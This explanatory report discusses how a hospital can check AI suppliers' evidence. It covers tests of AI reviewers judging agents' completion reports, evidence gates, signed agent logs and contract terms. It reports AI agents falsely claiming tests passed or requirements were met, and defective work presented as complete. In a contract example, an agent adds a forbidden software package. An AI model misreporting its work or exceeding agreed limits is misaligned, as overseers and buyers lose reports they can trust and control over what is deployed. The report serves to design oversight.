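A busy hospital might ask an AI model to read the supplier's documents and recommend a decision. In June 2026 de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral as reviewers. Each model read reports in which an AI agent stated that it had finished a task, and decided whether to accept the work.

The test included 30 matched pairs of reports. Both reports in a pair described the same task and the same fix in the same words, but in one case the work was secretly defective. The share of defective work that a reviewer accepted ranged from zero to 96.7%:

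| Reviewer | Defective work accepted on the agent's word |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3% |
| Mistral Large | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% |

No reviewer accepted the honest reports more often than the defective ones, as expected, since nothing in the text distinguished them. The four reviewers that accepted no defective work also rejected the matching honest reports, so they had not detected the defects. Across the whole test, these four accepted only 41.7% to 50% of the legitimate work. A bare report from the party that did the work therefore gave the reviewers no way to tell whether the work was defective, and the results depended on how readily each model trusted such reports.

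The researchers then required each reviewer to name the class of evidence behind its verdict, and a program discarded any verdict that relied on evidence below the required class. The share of defective work accepted fell to zero for all nine. A trusting reviewer could still believe the report, but it could not truthfully cite a test log it had not received. The program also discards verdicts on honest work submitted with only a report, so an honest agent has to supply better evidence.

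When the agent's report came with an attested log that named the failing tests, every reviewer caught the defect. In other cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect. The program excluded these notes and refused to accept the work, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 read them and flagged all but one of the defects. A hospital could use both approaches by letting weak evidence count against a model but never in its favour.

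The cases were synthetic, the researchers work for the company that is developing RAILS, and newer models have since come out. The method also relies on reviewers naming their evidence honestly. In a simulation, audits always caught dishonest reviewers eventually, after a median of about 547 rounds when auditors checked 2% of cases and 46 when they checked 40%. A simpler safeguard is for the software to record which files it gave the reviewer.

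A reviewer's verdict also depends on the evidence and instructions it receives. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), AI reviewers judged the same false answers alongside either a misleading or a clear wording of a software tool's output. For each of three kinds of error, they accepted the false answer 30 times out of 30 with the misleading wording and never with the clear wording. In a separate set of 46 false answers, they rejected every one only when they received the missing facts and had to judge whether the answer was correct, not just whether the output supported it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an AI judge adds most when it reads evidence that the worker did not use. The hospital should therefore give its reviewer the laboratory's raw results, not the supplier's summary of them.

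### Records written by AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work that release records describe. Kainan and Hershman quote Google's chief executive as saying in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. If an agent changes a model's settings, runs the tests and writes "all tests passed", that statement is a declaration by the supplier and needs evidence just as an engineer's would.

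*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked 10 fixes that agents in a working system had marked as passed, and found about 40% of the entries about code unverifiable. Other agents read these entries and might skip their own precautions as a result. *IACDM* (2026) describes a software process that required agents to produce a document showing what their plan covered. The agents marked the requirement as met throughout, but the document was almost always missing. The gate had checked the box the agent ticked instead of looking for the document.

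Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose signed records of an agent's whole session, including its instructions, the tools it used and the results. The software that captures the session, the stored log and the signing key are out of the agent's reach. A second program compares the log with the company's rules, and the gate blocks the work if the record is missing. They describe the design but do not report using it. A signed log written by an agent's own software is still a self-report because, as Sokolov puts it, "the witness is also the suspect". A test result is better evidence if it comes directly from the testing software, on a machine the agent cannot change.

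### What a gate costs

The checking itself takes little time. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate usually verified nine results on a laptop in less than half a millisecond. Most of the work is in repeating tests and having people review what the gate has stopped. A cautious rule that reran everything after any unexplained change repeated 54.7% of the steps in the 714 projects, more than three times as many as the projects' own rules.

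Gates also block good work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a final check on AI agents doing retail tasks. The check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. With it, about 21% of tasks ended in a wrongly accepted result, compared with 58% without it. That tradeoff is worthwhile where an error could harm a patient, but not for low-stakes work that is easy to undo. When a gate rejects something, it should also report what it looked for and what it found. Otherwise, as *IACDM* warns, nobody can tell a justified refusal from a fault in the gate, and the people or agents waiting on it get stuck.

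Quarantine may cause the longest delays, because most public models lack basic documentation. *Odyssey* (2026), a research project with a gate for models of scientific and technical knowledge, examined 129 older cases, admitting 6, quarantining 6 and leaving 117 awaiting review. If each review took two hours, one person would need almost six working weeks to finish them. A company that does not plan for this work will be under pressure to approve models without proper review.

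Companies can let someone else do the checking. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), they increasingly get open models for important uses from large platforms' catalogues, because the raw files come with too little evidence. Microsoft's route for importing Hugging Face models, for example, requires safe file formats and security scans. Using these catalogues shortens the queue, but the platforms' checks mostly address malicious code, so the buyer still has to ask about training data and safety tests. It also gives large platforms more control over which small developers reach customers.

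Small developers are the least able to afford producing evidence, and it costs the most to reconstruct after training. The hospital's supplier could save hashes, training logs and cloud bills during training at almost no cost. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) tested software that generates compliance records during training, on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. Automated checks can also save labour. Paul and Nandy's 43 checks found everything a manual expert audit had found on two company systems, with about 75% less work, though two systems are a small sample.

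Buyers can also accept weaker evidence when less is at stake. In a simulation with jobs worth between $1 and $100,000, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan found that no work got through when every job required hardware-attested evidence. When the requirement rose with the value of the job, 40.7% of the work got through, and 99.9% of the money still depended on attested or stronger evidence. The hospital could, for example, accept the supplier's word on energy use but pay for the safety test.

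### Terms for a contract

A gate inside the hospital does not oblige the supplier to cooperate, so the group needs the same rules in its contract. A lawyer would have to adapt the wording, but the terms can be short:

| Subject | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Required evidence | A schedule lists the evidence for each declaration, the pass mark and who must sign. |
| Missing evidence | The hospital accepts a version only by confirming it in writing. Silence, use or payment is not acceptance. |
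| Skipped tests | The supplier's statement that a change is immaterial does not replace a test in the schedule. |
| Signers | A tester approved by the hospital signs the safety results. The hospital may repeat any test with questions it keeps secret. |
| Expiry | Results lapse after 12 months, or earlier if the weights, tokenizer, system prompt, filters or reference documents change. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any such change. |
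| Waivers | Only a named hospital officer may waive an item, in a signed record that gives the reason and an end date. |
| AI agents | Test records come directly from the testing software. A summary by an AI agent counts as the supplier's own statement. |

The contract terms need consequences short of cancellation, because a hospital that relies on the software may be reluctant to cancel. In an example from RAILS, a buyer pays an agent's provider $1,500 to fix a fault. The agent fixes it but adds a software package that the agreement had forbidden. The buyer releases $1,300, keeps $200 to cover removing the package, and allows 24 hours for an appeal. The hospital could likewise hold back part of each payment until the evidence for that version arrives. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan caution that the parties may agree on too low a standard of evidence, and that courts in different countries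 give such records different weight.

The supplier also cannot honestly guarantee what the base model's developer never disclosed. Paul and Nandy note that, under the EU AI Act, a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model mostly relies on the developer's documents, under a written agreement, and documents the parts it controls, such as its fine-tuning data. The hospital's contract can likewise require full evidence for the supplier's own work and copies of the developer's documents for the base model, with "unknown" written wherever those documents leave a question unanswered. Each "unknown" then counts as missing evidence at the gate, and the named officer has to sign a waiver or turn the model down.
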